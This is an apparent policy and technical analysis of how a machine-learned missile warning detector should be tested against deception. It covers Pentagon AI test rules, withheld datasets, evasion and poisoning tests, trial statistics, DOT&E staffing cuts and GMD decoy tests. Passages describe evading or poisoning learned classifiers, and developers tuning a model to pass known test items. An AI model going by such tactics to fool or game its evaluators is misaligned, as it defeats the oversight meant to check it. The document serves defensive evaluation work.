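The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules for AI-enabled systems and lists the missile defense system among those it covers. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled data, which covers the example classifier. DoDI 5000.98 refers testers of AI to "DoDM 5000.97", apparently by mistake, so a contract should cite 5000.101 itself.

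The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". If the ground system also had a language model that summarised alarms for duty officers, these rules wouldn't cover the model, but the general duty to test the whole system still would. The Pentagon intends to extend the manual when test procedures for such software mature.

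Its most useful rule is that testers keep an independent dataset that they don't show to the developers. The developers have separate datasets for training, tuning and testing, and share the third with the testers. The independent dataset has no examples in common with those three. It has to represent real operations, include kinds of examples that were missing from the training data, and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". If the developers of the example detector could see the testers' staged heat sources beforehand, they could train the classifier to reject those and still know little about how it would handle a new one.

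A withheld dataset can't replace a deliberate attack, however, because the people who chose its scenes didn't know where this particular classifier is weak. A second run on the same scenes also proves less once developers have corrected the errors that the first run revealed. The manual calls for the dataset to grow over time, which helps if the new scenes include new deceptions.

The manual also tells testers to seek contract terms that give them the training data, the network's design and its trained parameters. With these, testers can carry out an attack based on full knowledge of the classifier. A customer who forgets to include such terms may have trouble getting access later.

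Survivability tests of AI "must" include data poisoning and evasion. Evasion is defined as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it produces inaccurate results. This definition doesn't mention access, authorisation or electronic interfaces, so it covers a staged heat source, whereas the wording of DO-326A leaves that open to argument. Poisoning is defined more narrowly, as manipulating data used for training or testing, and might not cover an opponent who simply flies misleading missile tests.

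The evasion requirement has some gaps:

- It appears under live fire testing, which attacks a system to find out what it can withstand. DoDI 5000.98 applies live fire testing to critical systems that can "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions". That describes a weapon better than a warning sensor, so a programme office could argue that the requirement doesn't apply.
- In the separate list for testing the AI model itself, evaluation under adversarial attack is something that testing "may include".
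- The manual does not set the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. A handful of slightly altered images could count as an evasion test.

These rules may change soon. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals to support faster purchasing. The evaluator should confirm which edition applies before relying on any clause.

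### Live sources, injected signals and simulation

A planner can present a deception to the example detector in three ways:

| Method | What a trial looks like | What it leaves out | Realistic number of trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live | Testers burn a heat source or fly a rocket in the satellite's view | Deceptions too dangerous or too secret to show | A few |
| Injected | Testers add a false source to real frames, or feed a false echo into the radar's receiver | The atmosphere and optics for the satellite, the antenna for the radar | Thousands |
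| Simulated | A computer calculates the scene, the sensor and the software's response | Anything the modellers got wrong or didn't think of | Millions |

Only live trials test the whole path from the scene to the duty officers. But other countries' satellites would see them too, so a realistic trial could reveal to an opponent which deceptions worry the testers. It could also cause alarm, as the Norwegian rocket did in 1995.

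Injection is a good compromise for testing the classifier, since the officers, the ground software and the background are all real, but what it tests depends on where the false signal enters. Adding a false source to finished frames can't show that a very bright source would have saturated the satellite's detectors. Feeding a false echo in behind the radar's antenna bypasses sidelobe blanking, which might have rejected the echo.

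The sensible order is to search for deceptions in simulation, inject the most successful ones, and stage a few of those live. If the same source gets clearly different scores live and injected, the testers can't trust the injected results until they know why. DoDI 5000.98 calls for this kind of loop, in which test data are used to correct the model.

### How testers validate a threat model

Simulations used as evidence have to pass three checks. Verification establishes that the builders made the model they intended, and validation establishes that the model is close enough to the real thing. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for a particular use. The Pentagon requires an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Accreditation applies only to the conditions specified in it, so a plume model accredited for ordinary launches is not accredited for disguised ones.

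Testers often have no real example of a deception to compare with their model. They can build a surrogate heat source, measure its brightness in each infrared band and confirm that it matches the intelligence description. But they can't find out whether the description is right by measuring the surrogate more carefully. The description might come from one blurred observation of a foreign test, or from an analyst's judgement about what the opponent could build.

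Testers can use a range of possible threats instead of a single best guess. For missile defense, DOT&E recommends "parametric" threats, which are models whose properties testers can vary methodically. For a heat source, these properties would include brightness, colour, duration and acceleration. If the detector fails only at the edge of the range, analysts can concentrate on whether an opponent could produce those conditions. The test still depends on choosing the right limits for the range, but an error in describing the threat does less damage than it would with a single guess.

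Validated threat models are scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated, and that the most capable adversaries develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. It also finds that testing space systems needs realistic threat surrogates in orbit, test chambers on the ground, and experienced staff who can judge whether a threat model is realistic enough.

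### How many trials each deception needs

To show with 95 percent confidence that the example detector meets its target of 99 launches in 100, testers need 299 disguised launches without a miss. But this plan is hard on good detectors. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.2 percent, five times better than the target. The chance of no misses in 299 trials is then only about 55 percent (0.998²⁹⁹), so the detector would fail the test nearly half the time. A planner can allow a miss or two in return for more trials:

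| Misses allowed | Trials needed for the same confidence | Chance that the good detector passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The planner has to choose the row before the test starts. Testers who begin with 299 trials, see a miss and carry on to 473 no longer have 95 percent confidence, because a bad detector has had two chances to pass.

Each class of deception needs its own trials, so testing three classes with two misses allowed in each would take 1,884 disguised launches. The Missile Defense Agency took part in two Air Force test launches of long-range missiles in fiscal 2025, and at that rate the trials would take more than 900 years. Rockets carry satellites into orbit hundreds of times a year, and a warning satellite can watch many of these ordinary launches at no extra cost. But almost all the disguised launches will have to be injected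 or simulated, so the result will depend more on the threat model than on the number of trials.

For confirmed false alarms, the figure of about 3,000 failed attempts likewise applies to each class.

When the aim is to find weak spots rather than measure a rate, careful design can reduce the number of trials needed. DoDM 5000.101 suggests combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. If ten conditions are each divided into ten bands, a tester can't cover every combination but can cover every pair of bands from different conditions in a few hundred trials. These trials would reveal a classifier that fails when a low sun coincides with a short rocket burn. They could miss a failure that requires three or four conditions at once, which an opponent could look for.

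### Recent tests of warning sensors

The public record shows that testers examined several warning sensors in fiscal 2025, but mainly for intruders and ordinary performance. DOT&E lists these tests of the large ground radars:

| Date | Radar | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Long Range Discrimination Radar | Cooperative and adversarial cyber tests, together with the command network |
| April to May 2025 | Early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska | Operational test by simulation after the object classification upgrade |
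| June 2025 | Long Range Discrimination Radar | Live tracking of a target representing an intercontinental missile |
| July 2025 | Early-warning radar at Fylingdales, England | Cooperative cyber test |

The Fylingdales test is the clearest recent example of a security test on a warning sensor. The Space Force's training command looked for vulnerabilities that could be exploited by an "insider" (roughly, someone with legitimate access) or a "nearsider" (roughly, someone without that access who can get close to the equipment). DOT&E approved the plan but did not observe the test, and the public report gives no result. Even a perfect result would cover only the links and the software, and not an opponent who sends a false echo into the antenna from hundreds of kilometres away.

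The Clear test is more relevant to deception, because it covered the software that classifies objects. Its stated aims were to evaluate effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The public summary doesn't mention false echoes or decoys, but testers may have included them, since DOT&E puts its detailed findings in a classified assessment. An evaluator with clearance should ask which threat models the simulation used and who accredited them.

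On the satellite side, the main recent step was a new set of mobile ground stations for the Space-Based Infrared System, under a programme called S2E2. *Space Force announces Operational Acceptance for SBIRS missile-warning system* (Daigle, 2025) reports that the Space Force accepted them for operations on 25 April 2025. According to Space Systems Command's *USSF reinforces resilience of National missile warning architecture*, they replace equipment from the 1960s, deliver more detailed and timely data, and should keep working in "contested and degraded conditions". That claim is about endurance, and a ground station that survives an attack will pass on a false scene as reliably as a true one. Acceptance therefore shouldn't count as evidence of how the system handles deception unless the test reports describe an attempt at it. Readers can check this in the separate article on S2E2 testing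 in DOT&E's annual report.

Infrared satellites also observed almost every missile defense test that year. Those tests provide real plumes from known missiles, which are useful for validating a plume model, but this does not establish that the tests used realistic countermeasures.

### Cuts to the test office

DOT&E, the office that approves these plans, has shrunk by about half. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The campaign group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* points out that the order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. The office has 173 systems to oversee, or nearly four per person at the new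 staffing level.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing an internal review, which found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a news report that the test office's budget was reduced by 80 percent.

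Opinions differed on how much harm the staff cuts would do. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, since the services still run the tests. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government (*Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025).

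GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the best evidence so far. It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise needed for some programmes. GAO expects effective oversight to be difficult if this continues.

The Pentagon's account in March was more favourable. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote in the DOT&E annual report that the office had kept its objectivity and independence and was working more closely with the services to avoid duplicating effort. Both accounts can be true, because an office can be independent and still have too few people. DOT&E plans to study gaps in expertise across the Pentagon's test workforce after the reductions, and it lists software integration and data analysis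 among the skills needed to test AI.

None of this shows that anyone has dropped a deception test. The Clear radar test began before the cuts, so they can't fully explain why DOT&E did not observe it. But reviewing a test plan for a learned missile warning detector requires people who understand infrared sensing, foreign missiles and machine learning, and such people were probably hard to find even when DOT&E had 94 staff. DOT&E's signature on a test plan is weaker evidence that the plan is adequate if nobody in the office could tell a serious evasion test from a token one, so the evaluator should find out who reviewed the evasion test.

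### How the duty differs from civil standards

The Pentagon's rules begin with an opponent, while the civil safety standards begin with failures and the security standards with unauthorised access.

| | Civil standards | Pentagon rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who describes the opponent | Usually the supplier, the integrator or the system's owner | Intelligence agencies |
| Who runs the tests | Mostly the supplier, sometimes under a regulator's eye | A military test agency |
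| Does the test cover deception from outside? | Unclear at best | Yes for electronic attack and for evasion of AI, less clearly for a staged scene |
| Is there a pass mark for deception? | No | Not in the manuals |
| What happens after a bad result | The regulator can withhold approval | DOT&E reports it, and the Pentagon can still field the system |

The main weakness of the military approach, shown in the last row, is that Section 4171 requires a programme to complete its operational test but not to pass it. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness DOT&E could judge in fiscal 2025, it found four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. By contrast, an aircraft manufacturer whose software missed a DO-178C objective would normally have to fix the problem, or justify the gap to the regulator, before the aircraft could carry passengers.

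The military approach also produces less consistent evidence. Suppliers of Level A software have all met the same 71 objectives, whereas detectors that have been through an evasion test may have faced very different attacks. DOT&E considered the testing adequate in only 16 of the 26 system evaluations it reported in fiscal 2025. Its criticisms of the others included inadequate simulations, too little data, and tests on a version that differed from the one in service. A deception test of a missile warning detector could easily have all three problems.

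## Judging countermeasure realism from US missile defense tests

Missile defense has the longest public record of testing sensors against deliberate deception. Since 1999 the United States has tried 20 times to hit a mock warhead in space with its Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD), which protects US territory against long-range missiles. Many of the targets carried decoys, objects that the defense might mistake for the warhead. Officials and critics have argued ever since about whether the decoys were realistic, and evaluators can use that debate to work out what to ask about any deception test.

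### Why decoys keep up with warheads

A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space for another 20 to 30 minutes, which engineers call the midcourse phase. Gravity accelerates every object equally, so a balloon released gently alongside the warhead follows almost the same path. Air would soon separate them, because it slows light objects much more:

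slowing due to air = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × area ÷ mass

If their drag coefficients are similar, the same air slows a 2-kilogram balloon 2.2 metres across about 2,000 times as strongly as a 500-kilogram warhead 0.75 metres across at the base. But there is almost no air above about 100 kilometres, and a warhead that has fallen to that height is less than a minute from its target, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022). A balloon also passes the energy check that can expose a forged radar track, because it really is coasting.

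Discrimination, the task of telling warheads from decoys and debris, therefore depends on what the objects look like. A radar can measure how strong each echo is and how it varies as the object spins or tumbles. With enough bandwidth, it can also measure length:

smallest length a radar can resolve = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A radar with a bandwidth of 10 megahertz has a range resolution of 15 metres, which is too coarse for examining a warhead less than two metres long. Increasing the bandwidth to 1 gigahertz improves the resolution to 15 centimetres. Early-warning radars work at low frequencies, where such wide bandwidths are impractical, so they are better at tracking objects than at identifying them.

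The interceptor's kill vehicle, which destroys the warhead by steering into it, carries an infrared sensor. The sensor measures brightness in several wavelength bands and how the brightness fluctuates, but it can't make out shapes until just before impact. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a sensor with 256 by 256 pixels. If its view is one degree wide, each pixel covers about a metre at a distance of 16 kilometres. At that distance, a warhead would be about two pixels across, and the kill vehicle would have less than three seconds left, too little time to change course by much.

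An opponent can build decoys that imitate the warhead, or disguise the warhead as a decoy by putting it inside a balloon. The opponent can also make every object look different, so that none matches what the defence expects. If the defence can't tell which object is the warhead, it has to shoot at all of them. GMD has 44 interceptors, and the American Physical Society expects operators to fire four or five at each suspicious object, so about ten convincing objects would use up the stock.

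### The intercept tests since 1999

In 1997 and 1998, before any attempt to hit a target, two kill vehicles flew past a mock warhead and nine decoys to observe them. According to Wright, the sensors could not distinguish some of the decoys from the warhead, and testers left those decoys out of later tests.

The table lists the 20 intercept tests. Most of the details come from Wright, who had to work out some of those for the later tests from published videos.

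| Test | Year | Decoys | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFT-3 | 1999 | One large balloon, about six times as bright as the warhead | Hit |
| IFT-4 | 2000 | Same type of balloon | Miss, because of a sensor problem |
| IFT-5 | 2000 | Same type, which did not inflate properly | Kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket |
| IFT-6, IFT-7 | 2001 | One smaller balloon, probably over three times as bright | Two hits |
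| IFT-8, IFT-9 | 2002 | The same, plus two small balloons dimmer than the warhead | Two hits |
| IFT-10, IFT-13C, IFT-14 | 2002–2005 | Never came into play | Three early interceptor failures |
| FTG-02 | 2006 | None | Glancing hit that did not destroy the warhead |
| FTG-03A | 2007 | None | Hit |
| FTG-05 | 2008 | Planned, but did not deploy | Hit |
| FTG-06, FTG-06A, FTG-07 | 2010–2013 | Planned | Three failures of the kill vehicle or its separation |
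| FTG-06B | 2014 | Apparently two | Hit |
| FTG-15 | 2017 | Apparently one, dimmer than the warhead | Hit |
| FTG-11 | 2019 | Unclear | Hit |
| FTG-12 | 2023 | Countermeasures of an undisclosed kind | Hit |

The American Physical Society counts 11 successes. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which runs the tests, also counts the glancing hit of 2006, which would make 12.

The balloons differed in brightness largely because they differed in size. If two balloons have the same temperature and coating, their brightness is proportional to the square of their diameter. The first balloon was 2.2 metres across and six times as bright as the warhead. Its replacement was 1.7 metres across, so it should have been about 3.6 times as bright as the warhead (6 × (1.7 ÷ 2.2)²). The small balloons were 0.6 metres across and should have been about 0.45 times as bright. A sensor programmed with these values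 in advance could pick out the warhead from brightness alone.

The kill vehicle's computer stored the expected appearance of each object in advance and looked for a match. In a real attack the opponent controls how the objects look, and the defence is unlikely to have such detailed information. During the July 2000 test, the programme's director learned that the balloon had not deployed properly and said on camera: "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle then failed to separate, so nobody found out how serious the problem was. Under the Pentagon's rule on withheld test data, a learned classifier would not have this advance information about the test objects.

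Testers simplified other conditions too. According to the American Physical Society, they timed every successful intercept so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. In the first 2001 test, the objects were far apart but almost in line with the approaching kill vehicle, so they stayed within its narrow view until late in the approach. The mock warhead in the 2017 test spun steadily, which kept its brightness constant. A tumbling warhead would flicker and be harder to hit.

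Decoys definitely deployed in only seven of the 11 successful tests. Even if these were independent trials with similar decoys, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the kill vehicle selects the warhead at least 65 percent of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). This bound excludes tests that ended in equipment failure and applies only to decoys as easy to recognise as these.

The 2019 test had a different problem, which is that it apparently included only one warhead. DOT&E's *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)* calls it the system's first operational flight test. MDA launched two interceptors, less than a minute apart, at a single missile. The first destroyed the warhead. The second found no other warhead and aimed for the next "most lethal object" it could identify, according to an MDA statement quoted in Mostly Missile Defense's *What Did FTG-11 Actually Prove?* (2019). That was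 a sensible choice, but without a second warhead, the test couldn't show how often the software would miss one.

### The case for starting with easy decoys

Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish ran MDA's predecessor when critics first accused it of making the tests too easy. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Ronald T. Kadish, USAF*, Kadish (2000) told Congress that this was "simply not the case". The two fly-by tests used many objects, like an eye chart, to find out how well the sensors could see. The intercept tests were meant to prove that one object could hit another at more than 15,000 miles per hour. If testers also used difficult decoys and the test failed, they would struggle to find out why. An independent panel had advised leaving decoys out of the early intercept tests.

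Kadish said the fly-by tests had shown better discrimination than the first version of the system needed, while Wright stresses the objects that the sensors could not tell from a warhead. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the first version only had to deal with a few missiles and simple countermeasures.

The test record supports Kadish's reasoning about early tests. Wright doesn't attribute any of the nine failures to a decoy. Most resulted from faults in the interceptor or the kill vehicle, and harder decoys would have taught engineers little about those faults.

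But the approach produces evidence about difficult decoys only if the programme reaches them. In June 2000, Kadish expected at least 16 more intercept tests of increasing difficulty by 2005. Only eight had taken place by early 2005, and the sixteenth was in 2017. Kadish's second *Statement of Lieutenant General Ronald T. Kadish, USAF* (2001) still described the approach as "walk-before-you-run". Twenty years later, according to the American Physical Society, no GMD flight test had included complex countermeasures, which the Pentagon defines as the "use of target dynamics and penetration aids". Testers had planned to use a tumbling warhead in 2001 and 2002, but Wright found that they had not done so by 2018.

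One reason may be that failure is expensive, since each test costs $200 million to $300 million. MDA also regards successful tests as a message to potential adversaries, and a harder test that failed would send them the wrong message, even though engineers would learn more from it.

The 2001 statement also shows how much a success rate depends on which tests are counted. Across several US programmes since 1984, Kadish reported 15 hits in the 17 tests that reached the final approach, or 88 percent. This is a fair measure of the homing technology, but it excludes interceptors that failed before the final approach, which defenders in a war would have to count. Kadish also acknowledged that some of the earlier targets had been "cooperative", with features that made them easier for the interceptor to find.

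### The dispute over the 2017 test

The 2017 test was the first against a target with the speed and range of an intercontinental missile. MDA's director, Vice Admiral James Syring, defended it in Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Test 'Realistic,' Syring Insists* (2017). The target had no homing beacon, and although the crews knew the day and rough time of the launch, the system received no notice when it happened. Syring said the test replicated the threat intelligence agencies expected in 2020. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) objected that the test seemed to represent an attack on Alaska, which the group considered unlikely, and that testers had simplified conditions in ways that made success more likely.

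The two sides also disagree about the decoys. According to Breaking Defense, they were designed to look as much like the warhead as possible on radar and in infrared. Wright examined MDA's video and found one decoy that was significantly dimmer than the warhead and a discarded rocket stage that was significantly brighter. The video is better evidence of what the kill vehicle's sensor detected, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because it may not show every wavelength band and contains no radar data.

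The evidence for the 2014 test is firmer because MDA rated the test's difficulty in a report to Congress. MDA placed the discrimination task near the "minimum" level and described it as comparable to earlier tests. An evaluator should ask whether such a rating exists for a test of a warning detector, since a supplier would find that much harder to dismiss than an outsider's reading of a video.

Secrecy around countermeasures makes these disputes hard to resolve in public. According to the Arms Control Association, Kadish complained that he could not answer critics because the relevant information was classified. The association also quotes Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, as saying of countermeasures that "this is a game where the offense clearly has an advantage".

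Independent reviewers with access to secret information are one way around this. In 2010 Congress had JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence, study how well the system could distinguish warheads from other objects. MDA released an unclassified summary seven years later. The American Physical Society reports that JASON recommended giving outside laboratories full knowledge of the programme so that they could criticise it, simulate alternatives and act as a red team. JASON also wanted MDA to work closely with intelligence agencies on the threats. In 2018, however, MDA was still using threat models that it had developed itself and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated.

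The American Physical Society expects GMD's effectiveness in battle to be low and finds little progress on distinguishing warheads from other objects. The study covered only North Korean missiles, and its members worked without the classified test results, but the Pentagon's own test office also describes a narrow range of tests.

### The test office's findings for fiscal 2025

In its fiscal 2025 assessment, DOT&E says GMD has demonstrated that it can defend the United States against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". It used almost the same words in fiscal 2018. The 2023 intercept, whose countermeasures remain secret, evidently didn't lead the office to extend its assessment beyond simple countermeasures.

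DOT&E attributes this to the limited variety of realistic countermeasures, electronic attack, debris and attack sizes in flight tests, ground tests and simulations. Since fiscal 2022, it has criticised MDA for often designing flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability. Such a test can show that two pieces of equipment work together, but its designers have little reason to include anything that might confuse that equipment. One exception in fiscal 2025 was an Army test in which a Patriot missile destroyed a manoeuvring target equipped for electronic attack, but the target represented an aircraft or cruise missile rather than a ballistic missile.

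Testers can't afford to fly every combination of missile, decoy and jammer, but simulation could fill some of the gaps. MDA was developing a simulation of the whole defence, from detection to intercept, but removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed" without one. Independent officials are accrediting MDA's existing models faster than before, but there is still no validated model of the debris left by an intercept. That matters for discrimination because debris from the first hit can confuse the sensors guiding the next interceptor.

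### The June 2025 radar test and later events

The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska has the specific job of telling warheads from decoys. MDA fielded it in late 2021, but delays and a faulty target postponed its first live test against a target representing an intercontinental missile until 23 June 2025, as Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025) recounts. The published descriptions of that test differ on the most important point:

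| Account | What the radar did | Countermeasures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDA | Acquired, tracked and reported the target | Not mentioned |
| DOT&E | Acquired, tracked and reported a "threat complex" | Not mentioned for this test |
| Lockheed Martin, which built the radar | Detected, tracked and discriminated the target | Present, of an unstated kind |

MDA describes the test in Hair (2025), *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, and the radar's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, describes it in *An American Shield* (2025). DOT&E's phrase suggests that the radar tracked several objects, which fits the manufacturer's account. But only Lockheed Martin, which sells the radar, claims that it identified the right one. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test. No interceptor flew, so the radar's output was used only in a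 simulated engagement.

DOT&E lists another test of the radar in August 2025, in which testers connected real hardware to simulated missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in January 2026 that a redesigned target vehicle had made its first flight, which could ease the shortage of realistic targets if testers give it realistic decoys. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests for Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense shield, aimed to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons. These are again demonstrations of particular capabilities.

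The next interceptor has also been delayed, by 18 months, because of motor problems, according to Novelly (2026) in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*. It will carry several kill vehicles so it can strike more objects, but the American Physical Society points out that this doesn't help identify the warhead.

Combat has provided evidence from attacks that testers did not design. MDA's director, Collins, told Congress that US, Israeli and partner forces had defeated large Iranian missile attacks from April 2024 to March 2026. DOT&E found MDA's analysis of real attacks "highly valuable" for improving software and choosing features to add to tests. However, these engagements involved regional defences and shorter-range missiles, so they provide little evidence of how well GMD would handle decoys in a long midcourse flight.

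### Questions to ask of any deception test

Applied to the example missile warning detector, this history suggests the following checks:

| Question | What to check for the example detector |
| --- | --- |
| How much did the fake differ from the real thing? | Compare a staged source with a real plume in every quantity the satellite measures, including how each changes over time |
| What did the developers know beforehand? | Find out whether the test sources, or recordings of similar ones, were in the training data |
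| Who chose the conditions? | Look for trials with a low sun, broken cloud and several events at once |
| Did the deception take place as planned? | Exclude trials in which the staged source failed to light or the false echo never reached the radar |
| Which trials count towards the success rate? | Ask for every attempt, including those that ended in equipment failure |
| What happened to deceptions that worked in early tests? | Run them again on the current version |
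| When will the tests get harder? | Ask for dates, and for limits on using the detector until then |
| Who says it succeeded? | Compare the supplier's account with that of an independent tester who was present |

A test that the detector always passes also does not show where it would start to fail, so testers need parametric threats that gradually become more like a missile. Intercept testers can rarely afford such a series at $200 million a flight, but testers of the example detector can run one with injected signals.

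### How far the comparison applies to missile warning

Decoys of this kind pose a much smaller problem for launch detection. An opponent releases them after the engines have stopped, when the satellite has already had several minutes to detect the plume. That plume is hot, whereas the kill vehicle has to detect small, cool objects in space. Breaking Defense describes discrimination as more demanding than detecting the launch. GMD's record is therefore no evidence that the example satellite classifier would miss a launch or raise a false alarm.

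Decoys also would not help an opponent who wanted to keep a real attack unconfirmed. The example system needs a radar track that matches the satellite's alarm, and each decoy gives the radar another object to find. Jamming would work better. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere might too, since the American Physical Society says it could prevent early-warning radars from tracking objects behind the ionised gas, but the explosion would alert the defenders that something was wrong.

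Decoys matter more for attack assessment, which means working out how large an attack is and where it is heading. If ten missiles each release one warhead and nine convincing decoys, a radar that can't tell them apart would report 100 possible warheads. The satellite would have counted only ten plumes, but one missile can carry several warheads, so officers couldn't safely dismiss the other 90 objects. National leaders might then believe they faced an attack large enough to destroy their own nuclear forces. A supplier claiming that a system accurately reports an attack's size would need evidence from tests with realistic decoys, even if the system's launch detector had passed every test with staged heat sources.
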